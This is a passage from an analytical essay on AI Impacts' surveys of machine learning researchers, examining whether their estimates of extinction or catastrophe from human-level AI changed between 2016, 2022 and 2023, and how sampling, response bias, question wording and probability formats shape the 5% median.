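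√(1.81² + 0.63²) ≈ 1.92

The mean estimate rose by 0.5 points, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −3.3 to +4.3 points (1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, either side). The results are therefore consistent with a fall of three points or a rise of four in researchers' average estimate.

The mean answer to the loss-of-control question fell by 1.1 points. The standard errors of the two means are 2.06 and 1.01 points, which combine to 2.29, so the 95% interval for the change runs from −5.6 to +3.4 points.

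Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 2022 survey, in which only 149 people answered the general extinction question. Even if every machine learning researcher in the world had answered it in 2023, the interval would still extend about 3.5 points either side. If 1,321 people had answered it in both years, the interval would extend about 1.7 points either side.

The value question had more respondents, so its changes are easier to measure. AI Impacts has not reported the standard deviation of the answers, but the standard deviation for the general extinction question can be used instead. It is probably too large, since fewer people gave very high answers to the value question in 2023, so the intervals for the mean are probably wider than necessary. The share giving at least 10% needs no such substitute, because its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the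 number of respondents.

| Measure | Period | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value question, mean | 2016 to 2022 | +5 | +2 to +8 |
| Value question, mean | 2022 to 2023 | −5 | −7 to −3 |
| Value question, share giving at least 10% | 2022 to 2023 | −10 | −15 to −6 |
| General extinction question, mean | 2022 to 2023 | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| Loss-of-control question, mean | 2022 to 2023 | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.4 |

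Chance is unlikely to explain any of the three changes on the value question: the rise in the mean after 2016, its fall after 2022, and the accompanying fall in the share of respondents giving at least 10%. However, these intervals account only for chance in who answered from the same pool, and not for differences between pools, such as the extra publication venues in 2023.

The mean answers to the extinction questions show no clear change, but this doesn't establish that the estimates stayed the same. A true fall of five percentage points on the general extinction question would have had about a three-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result. A fall of one or two points would usually have gone undetected.

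The probability that researchers gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment may have changed slightly between 2022 and 2023, but it did not fall by as much as the probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome. The interval for the general extinction question excludes a five-point fall like the one on the value question. The interval for the loss-of-control question just includes a fall of that size, but different people answered the two extinction questions, so their results can be combined. The average change, weighted toward the more precise result, is −0.2 points, with an interval from about −3.0 to +2.7, which also excludes a five-point fall.

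## Should an earlier arrival raise the estimated risk?

Respondents to the value question assume that HLMI will exist but are given no date for it, so they estimate the probability of an extremely bad outcome conditional on HLMI arriving. Someone who expected HLMI in 2060 in the 2022 survey and in 2047 a year later could consistently answer 5% both times.

An earlier date for HLMI should change a researcher's risk estimate only if the question sets a deadline or the researcher thinks the danger depends on when HLMI arrives.

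### Arrival and harm

When a question has a deadline, the risk is the product of two probabilities. For a deadline in year T,

risk by T = P(HLMI by T) × P(catastrophe, given HLMI by T)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher raises the probability of HLMI within a century from 75% to 85% but still gives HLMI a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. The risk rises from 0.75 × 5% = 3.75% to 0.85 × 5% = 4.25%. This large change in the timing estimate adds half a percentage point to the risk, and even certainty that HLMI will arrive within the century would raise it only to 5%.

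A nearer deadline makes the change proportionally larger. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If the chance for the same year was about 40% in the 2022 forecast, the risk by 2047 would rise from 2% to 2.5%, an increase of a quarter instead of about an eighth. With no deadline, as in the general extinction question, only the chance that HLMI ever arrives matters, and an earlier arrival date need not change that chance.

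The formula leaves out catastrophes that happen before HLMI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results went further, objecting that HLMI forecasts are little help in judging how close a lethal system is. This objection has some force because the survey defines HLMI so strictly that a system could be very good at designing weapons long before it qualified.

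The formula also hides any delay between HLMI and the harm. If catastrophe would follow thirty years after HLMI, then only an arrival at least thirty years before the deadline counts. A fuller version adds up the possible arrival years t:

risk by T = P(catastrophe by T without HLMI) + Σ P(HLMI arrives in t) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival in t)

In this version the danger can differ from one arrival year to another, which the simple product does not allow.

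### What the 100-year question could have shown

Only the 100-year question includes a time limit, and there is no figure from an earlier round to compare with its result. The 2024 survey could provide a second figure if it kept the question.

A comparison might still miss the effect of timing. A researcher who worked out 3.75% one year and 4.25% the next would probably write down 4% or 5% both times, so the median would barely change. The mean is more sensitive, but the answers vary so much that each survey would need about 31,000 responses for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point rise, and the 2023 survey collected only 655.

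The 2023 answers also suggest that an earlier date had little room to raise the figure. The mean was 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no time limit. Taken at face value, respondents placed all but 1.8 points of the risk within the century already. If an earlier HLMI date brought that remainder forward as well, the mean would rise by 1.8 points, but two rounds of 655 answers could measure a change only to within about 2.4 points either way. (Different people answered the two questions, and the 1.8-point gap is itself uncertain by about two points.)

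### Why an earlier arrival might be more dangerous

The deadline effect is small because it holds the second probability fixed at 5%. If having less time to prepare makes HLMI more dangerous, the answer to the value question should rise too.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022. That figure lies between 90%, a rough value for a world that had done no work on alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue goals that are good for people, and 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for this century, which allows for a serious effort to reduce the risk. McAleese supposes that research lowers the risk by about one percentage point a year, so solving the alignment problem would take around 50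 years.

McAleese did not apply this rate to the AI Impacts dates. If it is applied, and superintelligence arrives at the same time as HLMI, the risk would be 12% for an arrival in 2060 and 25% for one in 2047. Moving the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116 would not change the risk, because both dates fall long after the research would be finished.

McAleese says these figures are very uncertain, and the essay's argument requires only that they be roughly the right size. If researchers had believed in a rate like this, and nothing else had changed their minds, their mean answer to the value question should have risen by about 13 points between 2022 and 2023, but it fell by five. Either most researchers do not connect the danger with the date in this way, or something else lowered their estimates by more than the earlier expected arrival raised them.

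AI developers have a similar problem preparing, because safety research that needs ten more years would not help them if advanced AI came sooner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it plausible that AI will match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks before 2030. It therefore advises developers to have an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if such a system came soon.

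An earlier arrival would also give governments and other institutions less time to prepare. The blogger thezvi, for example, thinks it is extremely important to lay the groundwork now for slowing AI development later.

Another worry is that the transition would be faster. If AI systems take over AI research, they could bring HLMI forward and leave less time between systems that people can correct and systems they can't. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers about two decades sooner than the 2022 respondents had. thezvi thinks it obvious that technological progress would speed up at least tenfold once machines did everything better than people.

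### Why it might not be

McAleese also gives reasons why an early arrival could lower the risk. One is that safety researchers have to experiment on the systems they have. If HLMI arrives soon, developers will probably build it with methods like today's, and present experiments will apply to it. If it arrives in fifty years, it may work quite differently, and much of the present work could be wasted.

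A year of research is more useful shortly before the arrival, because by then researchers know which kind of system they are trying to make safe. McAleese also expects the number of alignment researchers to grow as the problem seems more urgent, which would make the last years the most productive. On this view, an arrival 13 years earlier would mostly remove less useful years from the middle of the wait. McAleese nonetheless assumes steady progress, guessing that diminishing returns to research roughly cancel out these effects.

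A later arrival could also add risk if a fast transition is dangerous, because of what McAleese calls a hardware overhang. Computers keep improving while researchers look for the right methods, so the longer the search takes, the more computing power is available when it succeeds. A late discovery could then lead to a sudden jump in what AI can do.

McAleese's remaining argument for an early arrival is that a well-aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and engineered diseases. These are what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity stays vulnerable, as opposed to step risks, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. Each year without that protection adds to the state risk. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001% a year, far less than the 1% that McAleese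 expects a year of alignment research to remove. Risks from new technologies are much larger and could outweigh the benefit of waiting. A survey respondent who accepts this argument might want superintelligence sooner, but would have no reason to lower an estimate of the risk from AI itself.

Respondents to the 2023 survey did not generally answer as if an earlier arrival meant more danger. AI Impacts asked 675 of them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose faster progress (16% much faster), 35% chose slower progress (5% much slower), and 27% chose the current pace. Some may have been thinking of medicine or economic growth, so the answers are only indirect evidence about risk.

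thezvi finds them reasonable for people who expect HLMI in 2047, since slowing down from 2024 to 2029 would achieve little if the danger were more than twenty years away. On this account, people should favour slowing down if HLMI could plausibly arrive within ten years, keep to the current pace if it is more likely to take between ten and 25, and speed up if it is almost certainly further off. thezvi calls the date a crux, meaning a belief that would change the conclusion if it changed, and would like to see the answers about speed broken down by expected date.

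### What researchers expect after HLMI

The surveys also asked about the period just after HLMI, in three questions on an "intelligence explosion". This is the idea that AI systems which do nearly all research would improve technology, including AI, faster and faster. Each respondent who reached this part of the survey received one of the three. Two begin by assuming that HLMI exists, as the value question does, and the other asks whether the argument for an explosion is broadly correct. Grace and colleagues list the medians, with the number of answers in brackets:

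| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
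| The argument for an explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but none of the five medians changed. Only one of them changed between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date barely moved.

Researchers seem to expect the same sequence of events, only earlier. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI. But the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, so those thirty years would now end in 2077 instead of 2090. If respondents think HLMI will have the same consequences whenever it arrives, an earlier date gives them no reason to change their answers to the value question.

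As with the 5%, individual answers could have shifted somewhat without changing these medians. The question about the argument used five broad bands instead of exact percentages. In 2023, 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. If another 4% of respondents had moved into the "unlikely" bands, the median would have been there too.

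thezvi has a more basic objection, which is that the answers make little sense. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people is already vastly better than they are, so a 10% chance of reaching that point within two years is far too low. thezvi also finds it absurd to expect a "neutral" outcome from such a machine, and suspects that many respondents had not thought hard about what would follow HLMI. If so, the steady medians may reflect habit more than a considered view that dates are irrelevant.

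The answers are easier to defend on a close reading of the definition. HLMI might outperform human workers only narrowly, and governments or companies might limit its use. Even if machines did all research, they might have to wait for laboratories, factories and clinical trials. A cautious two-year forecast is therefore not absurd, but it is harder to defend if one expects companies to adopt HLMI as soon as it exists.

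### Do researchers with earlier dates give higher risks?

Grace and colleagues compared demographic groups' answers about timing and risk, but did not report whether respondents who expected HLMI sooner also saw more risk.

The nearest thing to evidence is a comparison of respondents by where they took their first degree, in which the group that expected HLMI earlier also gave a higher risk. In 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median answer on human extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those with first degrees from North America or Europe.

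On the value question, however, the Asian group, which gave the earliest dates, was slightly more hopeful than the rest. Its median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, against 10% for the other groups, and for a bad but not extreme outcome it was 10%, against 15% in North America. Its median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in the other groups.

Even a consistent difference between groups would not prove that individuals' arrival dates are linked to their risk estimates. Within the Asian group, the people who gave the earliest dates might have given the lowest risks. The groups could also differ in research area, age, or how they read the questions. And because people round their answers, the difference in extinction estimates may be smaller than it looks.

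The anonymised 2023 answers are public, so anyone can test the link directly. An analyst would find the year in which each respondent's HLMI curve reaches 50%, then calculate the rank correlation between those years and the respondents' risk estimates. A rank correlation uses only the order of the answers, so answers of "never" would not distort it. The analyst should separate people who gave years from people who gave probabilities, because the two formats produce dates 17 years apart.

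The views described above predict different results:

| View | Value question | 100-year question |
|---|---|---|
| The date makes no difference to the danger | No correlation | Earlier dates go with higher risk |
| Less time makes HLMI more dangerous | Earlier dates go with higher risk | Earlier dates go with higher risk |
| An early HLMI is safer because it resembles today's systems | Earlier dates go with lower risk | Unclear, since the two effects oppose each other |

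Nearly all of the 1,714 people who gave a date for HLMI also answered the value question, which is enough people to detect a correlation as weak as about 0.07. Only about 400 of them would have received the 100-year question, so a correlation with those answers would need to be at least about 0.14 to be detected.

A correlation between earlier dates and higher risk estimates could still have another cause. Someone impressed by AI in general may expect it both to arrive soon and to be dangerous, without thinking that one leads to the other. To check, an analyst would need to follow the same people over time and see whether those who moved their dates earlier also raised their risk estimates. AI Impacts resurveyed some earlier participants in 2022, but that was before the large shift in dates.

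## Could changes in who answered explain the stability?

Most of the 2023 respondents were new to the survey. Even if everyone who answered in 2016 and 2022 had returned, they would have made up fewer than 1,100 of the 2,778. This change in respondents can distort comparisons between rounds. In each round, between 79% and 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not answer, so any single round may be a poor guide to what the field thinks.

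### A growing field

NIPS and ICML had roughly five times as many authors at the time of the 2022 survey as in 2016, judging by the number of people AI Impacts invited. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so they entered it after the first survey.

An unchanged median therefore doesn't show that individual researchers kept the same opinion. The researchers of 2016 could have raised their estimates while newcomers with lower ones joined the field. The 2023 answers point the other way, because people with less experience were somewhat more worried. Grace and colleagues give the share of each group that put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more:

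| Group, 2023 | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years | 48.0% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |

If about half of the respondents had five or more years in their field, then roughly 61% of the less experienced half must have put the risk at 5% or more. That share is about seven points higher than among the more experienced half, so a 20-point increase in the proportion of less experienced respondents would raise the overall share by only about 1.4 points. The median respondent's experience also differed by only about a year between 2016 and 2023.

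### The four added venues

About 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The other 42% had published only at the venues that AI Impacts added that year. The two groups gave similar dates for HLMI, and their dates differed by less than seven months for 35 of the 38 milestones that Grace and colleagues list.

All 38 comparisons are about dates, though. The team did not publish a comparison of the risk answers, so authors from the added venues may have been more or less worried than the rest.

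In 2022, the mean answer to the value question was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. In 2023, the published figures were 9% and 38%. If the NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2023 held the same views as the 2022 respondents, authors from the added venues would need a mean of about 2%, with only 24% of them giving at least 10%, to produce the 2023 results.

The added venues could also have hidden a rise among NeurIPS and ICML authors. If half of them had given at least 10% in 2023, their median would have doubled to 10%. Since 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%, the share among everyone else would then have been only 21%.

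Gaps this wide seem unlikely between two groups of machine learning researchers who gave nearly the same date for HLMI. AI Impacts could settle this by publishing the NeurIPS and ICML authors' 2023 risk answers separately.

### Payment and unfinished questionnaires

AI Impacts also paid participants $50 in 2023, but mentions no payment in 2022. Money attracts researchers who would otherwise not take part, and they may care less about the long-term future of AI. If they also see less risk, the payment could explain part of the fall in the answers to the value question.

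Payment may also have led more people to finish the survey. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, compared with 73% (536 of 738) in 2022. Similarly, 97% of respondents answered the value question in 2023, compared with 76% (559) in 2022. The 2022 result therefore leaves out about 179 people who started the survey, most of whom probably left before they reached the question.

In 2022, about 268 of the 559 who answered (48%) gave an estimate of at least 10%. If 30% of the missing 179 would have done the same, the 2022 share would have been 44%, and the fall to 38% in 2023 would have been little more than half as large. The missing people could explain the whole fall only if no more than about a dozen of them would have given at least 10%.

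If answers to the value question fell because the respondents were a less worried group, answers to the extinction questions should have fallen too, but they fell by less, if at all. A change in who took part could explain this only if it brought in researchers who were less worried than earlier respondents about "extremely bad" outcomes but about equally worried about extinction.

### Who did not answer in 2023

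A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The answers could still be unrepresentative if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently.

To find out who was missing, the team took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. It looked up each person's gender, region, citations, PhD starting year and type of employer, using public information and making its best guess where that was unclear. Four groups were less likely than average to respond:

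| Group | Response rate relative to average | How its members answered | Effect of the gap on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome, slightly more hope of good ones | Slightly too gloomy |
| Women | 66% | Less probability on both extremes | Too much weight on the best and worst outcomes |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave at least 5%, against 57.8% overall | Risk very slightly too low |
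| People in Asia | 84% | Same 5% median on the value question, but 10% instead of 5% on extinction | Extinction risk too low |

Industry researchers responded at 61% of the average rate of 15%, so about 9% of them answered. These figures are from the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. The journal version rewords the figures for industry researchers and women, comparing respondents with non-respondents instead of with everyone on the list. On that reading, industry researchers responded at about 65% of the average rate and women at about 70%.

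None of the four gaps could have changed the results much. Industry researchers gave medians of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome and 30% for an "on balance good" one, compared with 10% and 25% for academics. Only about one in ten researchers in the two samples were women. Even if women's mean for an extremely bad outcome was half the overall mean of 9%, their low response rate would have raised the overall mean by less than 0.2 percentage points.

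The gap for Asia is the only one of the four that clearly affects the extinction answers, and it makes them too low. Grace concludes in AI Impacts' FAQ that an unbiased survey would find AI "sooner and more risky" in this respect. However, according to the papers, the response rate is for people in Asia, while the answers come from people who took their first degree there, so the two figures match only loosely.

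Citations are also an imperfect measure of seniority. The team looked up when people started their PhDs but did not publish response rates by start date. If researchers with 20 or more years in their field responded as rarely as highly cited authors did, their low response rate would make the survey's risk figure too high, because only 48% of those who did respond put the risk at 5% or more.

The comparison covers only information the team could look up, which doesn't include researchers' private opinions about extinction. Two academics of the same age, gender and country may disagree about the risk, and the more worried one may be more willing to take a survey about the future of AI.

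### How much bias would lower the median?

The median is 5% or more as long as at least half of the researchers give 5% or more. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents did. If *s* is the share of non-respondents who would have done so, then the share for everyone on the list is

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × *s*

This equals 50% when *s* is 48.6%. So if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%, the median for everyone would be below 5%.

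| Non-respondents who would give at least 5% | Share of everyone giving at least 5% | Median for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 5% |
| 52% | 53% | 5% |
| 48.6% | 50% | on the borderline |
| 40% | 43% | below 5% |
| 30% | 34% | below 5% |

Non-respondents would need to be only nine percentage points less likely than respondents to put the risk at 5% or more. That could happen if 17.3% of the researchers who see at least a 5% risk answered the survey, and 12.7% of those who see a smaller risk did. The second group's response rate would then be 84% of the average. The team found a gap of the same size for people in Asia, and larger gaps for industry researchers, women and highly cited authors.

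The median would be harder to raise. It would reach 10% only if more than 52% of the non-respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, compared with 38% of those who answered.

In 2022, by contrast, a small difference between respondents and non-respondents would have changed the published median. The response rate was 17%, and 48% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If just over 50% of non-respondents had done the same, a difference of only two or three points, the median for everyone would have been 10%.

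### Grace's replies

The calculation shows how bias could affect the result, but it isn't evidence that bias occurred. In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace argues that greater participation by worried researchers is unlikely to explain the 5% result.

One reason is that the invitation was vague. In 2023 it described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have guessed that the survey covered risk. Grace doubts that many did, because the linked pages don't feature extinction prominently.

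In 2022 Grace also sent invitations under different names and logos, including Oxford's and that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Before reminders, the response rate was 8% or 9% for every logo. This was not a careful experiment, because Grace was trying to raise the response rate and changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, but a strong effect of the logo would probably have been visible.

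Some people saw questions before deciding whether to answer. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace considers the possible bias small, and it is if these people left for ordinary reasons. But if all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would drop from 57.8% to 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. That scenario is very unlikely, since many of them probably left before the page that mentioned extinction.

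The high completion rate is stronger evidence. If questions about extinction put sceptics off, some of them should have quit on reaching those questions, but nearly all of the 2023 respondents finished the survey. Grace considers the worst case, in which the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried of all. The true median would then be at about the 47.5th percentile of the published answers for the value question, and at the 45th percentile for the extinction questions, which a few people skipped. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

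The same test is much less reassuring for 2022. If the 179 people who did not answer the value question that year were the least worried, the true median would be at the 34th percentile of the published answers. That percentile falls among answers above 0% but below 10%, so the median could have been well under 5%. Grace's reply about completion is better evidence for the level of the 2023 result than for the comparison with 2022.

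Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. A few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer one would expect from a safety researcher. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5% and were excluded, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not change.

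Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%. People who had thought so little about AI are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared it.

This is a good answer to the worry that alarmed researchers responded in disproportionate numbers. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that unconcerned researchers chose not to respond, because they would be missing from every group, including the one that had thought little about the subject.

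There is a little evidence about people who avoid the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link where they could explain why they were declining. Only twelve of the tens of thousands of people on the list replied. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as more support for slowing AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems.

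Grace suggests that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though probably fewer, and that even then the effect would be small. The formula above also gives a small effect. If 10% of non-respondents were objectors who would all have given less than 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of everyone would give at least 5%. Objectors would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents to bring the median below 5%. Two out of twelve volunteers is 17%, but twelve is far too few to support an estimate either way.

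Together, these replies make it unlikely that the 5% median arose because worried researchers were heavily overrepresented among respondents. They are weaker evidence against a modest difference in willingness to answer between worried researchers and others, and correcting for such a difference would be enough to lower the median to perhaps 2% or 3%.

### Answers by amount of prior thought

If interest in the subject makes people more likely to respond, it could raise the survey's estimates, because more interested respondents gave higher answers to the extinction questions. In 2023 the median was 9% for respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of these machines, and 5% for those who had thought little. Few people answer exactly 9%, so the group that had thought more was probably very close to a median of 10%.

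Grace and colleagues point out that this is hard to interpret. Thinking about a problem may improve a person's estimate of it, but worried people also have more reason to think about it.

For the value question, the 71% reported for people who had thought a lot is not the only figure that conflicts with the published medians. One table in the preprint gives the share of each group whose answer was above 10%, and the next gives each group's median:

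| | Thought little (621 people) | Thought a lot (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcome: share above 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely good outcome: median | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad outcome: share above 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Extremely bad outcome: median | 5% | 5% |

If 68% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. If only 41% do, the median can't be as high as 15%. The 71% is also incompatible with the median below it, and only the 34% is compatible. An accidental swap of the two columns of percentages would explain the figures for extremely good outcomes, but not the 71%.

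The journal version, published in October 2025, repeats both tables unchanged and cites this appendix for the claim that people who had thought more gave higher credence to extremely bad outcomes. The 71% needs to be recalculated from the public anonymised answers before it is quoted. Grace's argument about people who had thought little doesn't depend on that figure, because it uses the medians for the extinction questions.

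### What it would take to hide a trend

Bias that stays the same from one survey to the next makes the level wrong but leaves the trend roughly intact. For the share of researchers who give at least 10%, say,

change in the survey = change in the field + change in the bias

If the survey overstated this share by nine points every time, the difference between rounds would be unaffected. The bias could hide a real change only if it also changed, by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

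Suppose that the 2022 respondents were typical of the field, so that 48% of all researchers would have put the risk at 10% or more, and that this share rose to 53% in 2023. The median for the whole field would then have doubled from 5% to 10%. For only 38% of the 2023 respondents to give 10% or more, about 11% of the researchers with estimates that high would have had to answer the survey, compared with 20% of the others. In 2022, the two groups would have been equally likely to answer.

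Paying people could have pushed the result in this direction by drawing in researchers who cared little about the subject, but payment would have had to make the less worried almost twice as likely to answer as the more worried. The survey's growing fame could instead have raised the figure and hidden a fall, if worried researchers increasingly recognised the survey and made a point of taking it. Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the median was the same in 2023 as in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, which suggests that recognition made little difference.

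Bias from who answered could have hidden a change in opinion without exactly offsetting it, because the median stays at 5% over a wide range of answers. But to hide a lasting rise or fall since 2016, the bias would have had to keep shifting in the opposite direction while the response rate, the payment and the list of venues were all changing for other reasons.

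## How far does the wording of the questions produce the 5% figure?

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The three groups could differ in how worried or well informed they were only by chance, and any bias in who took the survey affected all three alike. A clear difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from the wording.

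### Three wordings in one survey

The 100-year and loss-of-control questions each narrow the general extinction question, which should lower the answers or leave them unchanged.

Adding a 100-year time limit to the question lowered the answers slightly. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that 47% of those asked the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 41% of those asked the 100-year question. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 1 to 10 percentage points. The median was 5% for both questions because so many people gave exactly that answer.

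The loss-of-control question produced higher estimates than the general question. Its median was 10%, twice as high, and its mean was 3.2 points higher, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.5. But the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one, which also includes catastrophes that AI causes without anyone losing control of it, such as terrorists using it to design a virus. Of the 1,345 researchers who rated the danger of AI helping dangerous groups make such tools, 73% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

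Nobody answered both versions, but some people who saw the narrower question would presumably have given a lower number if they had seen the broader one.

One likely reason the more specific question drew higher estimates is the conjunction fallacy, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People often judge a specific story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because the details make it easier to imagine. "Human inability to control" AI supplies a cause, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one. Some people may also have misread the question as "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" A high answer to that question would be consistent with a low answer to the general one.

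On either explanation, few respondents can have calculated their answer by listing the possible routes to catastrophe and adding up the probabilities. Most seem to have had a rough idea of whether the risk was negligible, small or large, and to have picked a number to match. If so, an answer of 5% instead of 10% is weak evidence of what someone believes.

Still, these differences are modest. The three means lie between 14.4% and 19.4%, whereas asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date for human-level AI by 69 years. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace concludes only that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, which is true for all three wordings.

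### What counts as "extremely bad"?

The value question is less specific than any of these, because respondents can read the words "e.g. human extinction" in two ways. Some may count only disasters comparable to extinction, while others may treat extinction as the worst of many extremely bad outcomes, such as a lasting dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people. Respondents also have to decide for themselves where "on balance bad" ends and "extremely bad" begins.

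AI Impacts added questions about extinction in 2022, and their medians were similar to the median for "extremely bad" outcomes. Grace guessed from this that much of the probability on "extremely bad" referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. The 2023 paper is more cautious, saying only that the results "might suggest" this.

The similar medians are weak evidence that respondents had the same disasters in mind, since people can imagine quite different ones and still choose the same round number. The 2023 means also make that inference harder to accept, because the mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome but 16.2% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. If extinction and permanent disempowerment both count as extremely bad outcomes, they can't be more probable than extremely bad outcomes as a whole.

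In this case the same people answered both questions. For the means to differ by seven points, at least 7% of respondents must have given the higher number to extinction or disempowerment. The share could be that low only if each of them answered 0% to one question and 100% to the other, so the real share must be much larger. The exact number could be counted from the public answers.

Some of them may have had good reasons. A researcher might expect AI systems to take over every important decision while people go on living comfortably, and might call that permanent disempowerment but not an extremely bad outcome. Another might expect a catastrophe from AI less capable than HLMI, which the value question doesn't cover. However, the value question tells people to assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise their answers to it.

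The extinction questions are also ambiguous because they combine literal extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. Literal extinction may be a small part of the total, given the respondents' comments and Grace's impression that AI researchers commonly worry more about other problems.

Grace thinks the distinction between extinction and disempowerment is unimportant for many purposes, since either would be a disaster. But according to the FAQ, "risk of extinction" is a misleading summary if most respondents were thinking of something else, partly because the two terms may suggest different causes. A virus could kill everyone within months, while a gradual transfer of power to machines might kill nobody. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates the survey's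 finding.

### Percentages and odds

A much larger effect appeared in a survey of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, spent four months debating threats to humanity. The team also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions, first asking for answers as percentages.

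In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities before they answered. The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". A reader quoted the results in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post in which the tournament's organisers presented their 2023 report:

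| Median estimate by college graduates | As a percentage | As 1-in-X, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000. Both are close to a million, or six orders of magnitude. (The 5% in this table matches the AI Impacts median only by coincidence, because it includes nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause.)

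If AI researchers are as sensitive to the format as these graduates, the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys could result largely from asking for percentages. People mostly see percentages used for chances that are neither tiny nor close to certain, as in elections and weather forecasts. A blank followed by a percent sign may therefore suggest a whole number between 1 and 99.

The experiment can't show whether the percentages were too high or the odds too low. The examples could have influenced people as much as the percent sign did. Both low medians are slightly below 1 in 10 million, the rarest of the examples quoted above. Many participants may have judged extinction less likely than anything on the list and picked a slightly larger denominator.

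There is also reason to doubt the lower figure. McAleese estimates the risk from natural disasters at about 0.0001% a year, or roughly 1 in 13,000 by 2100. The graduates' 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower, although it is supposed to include natural disasters, nuclear war and AI together.

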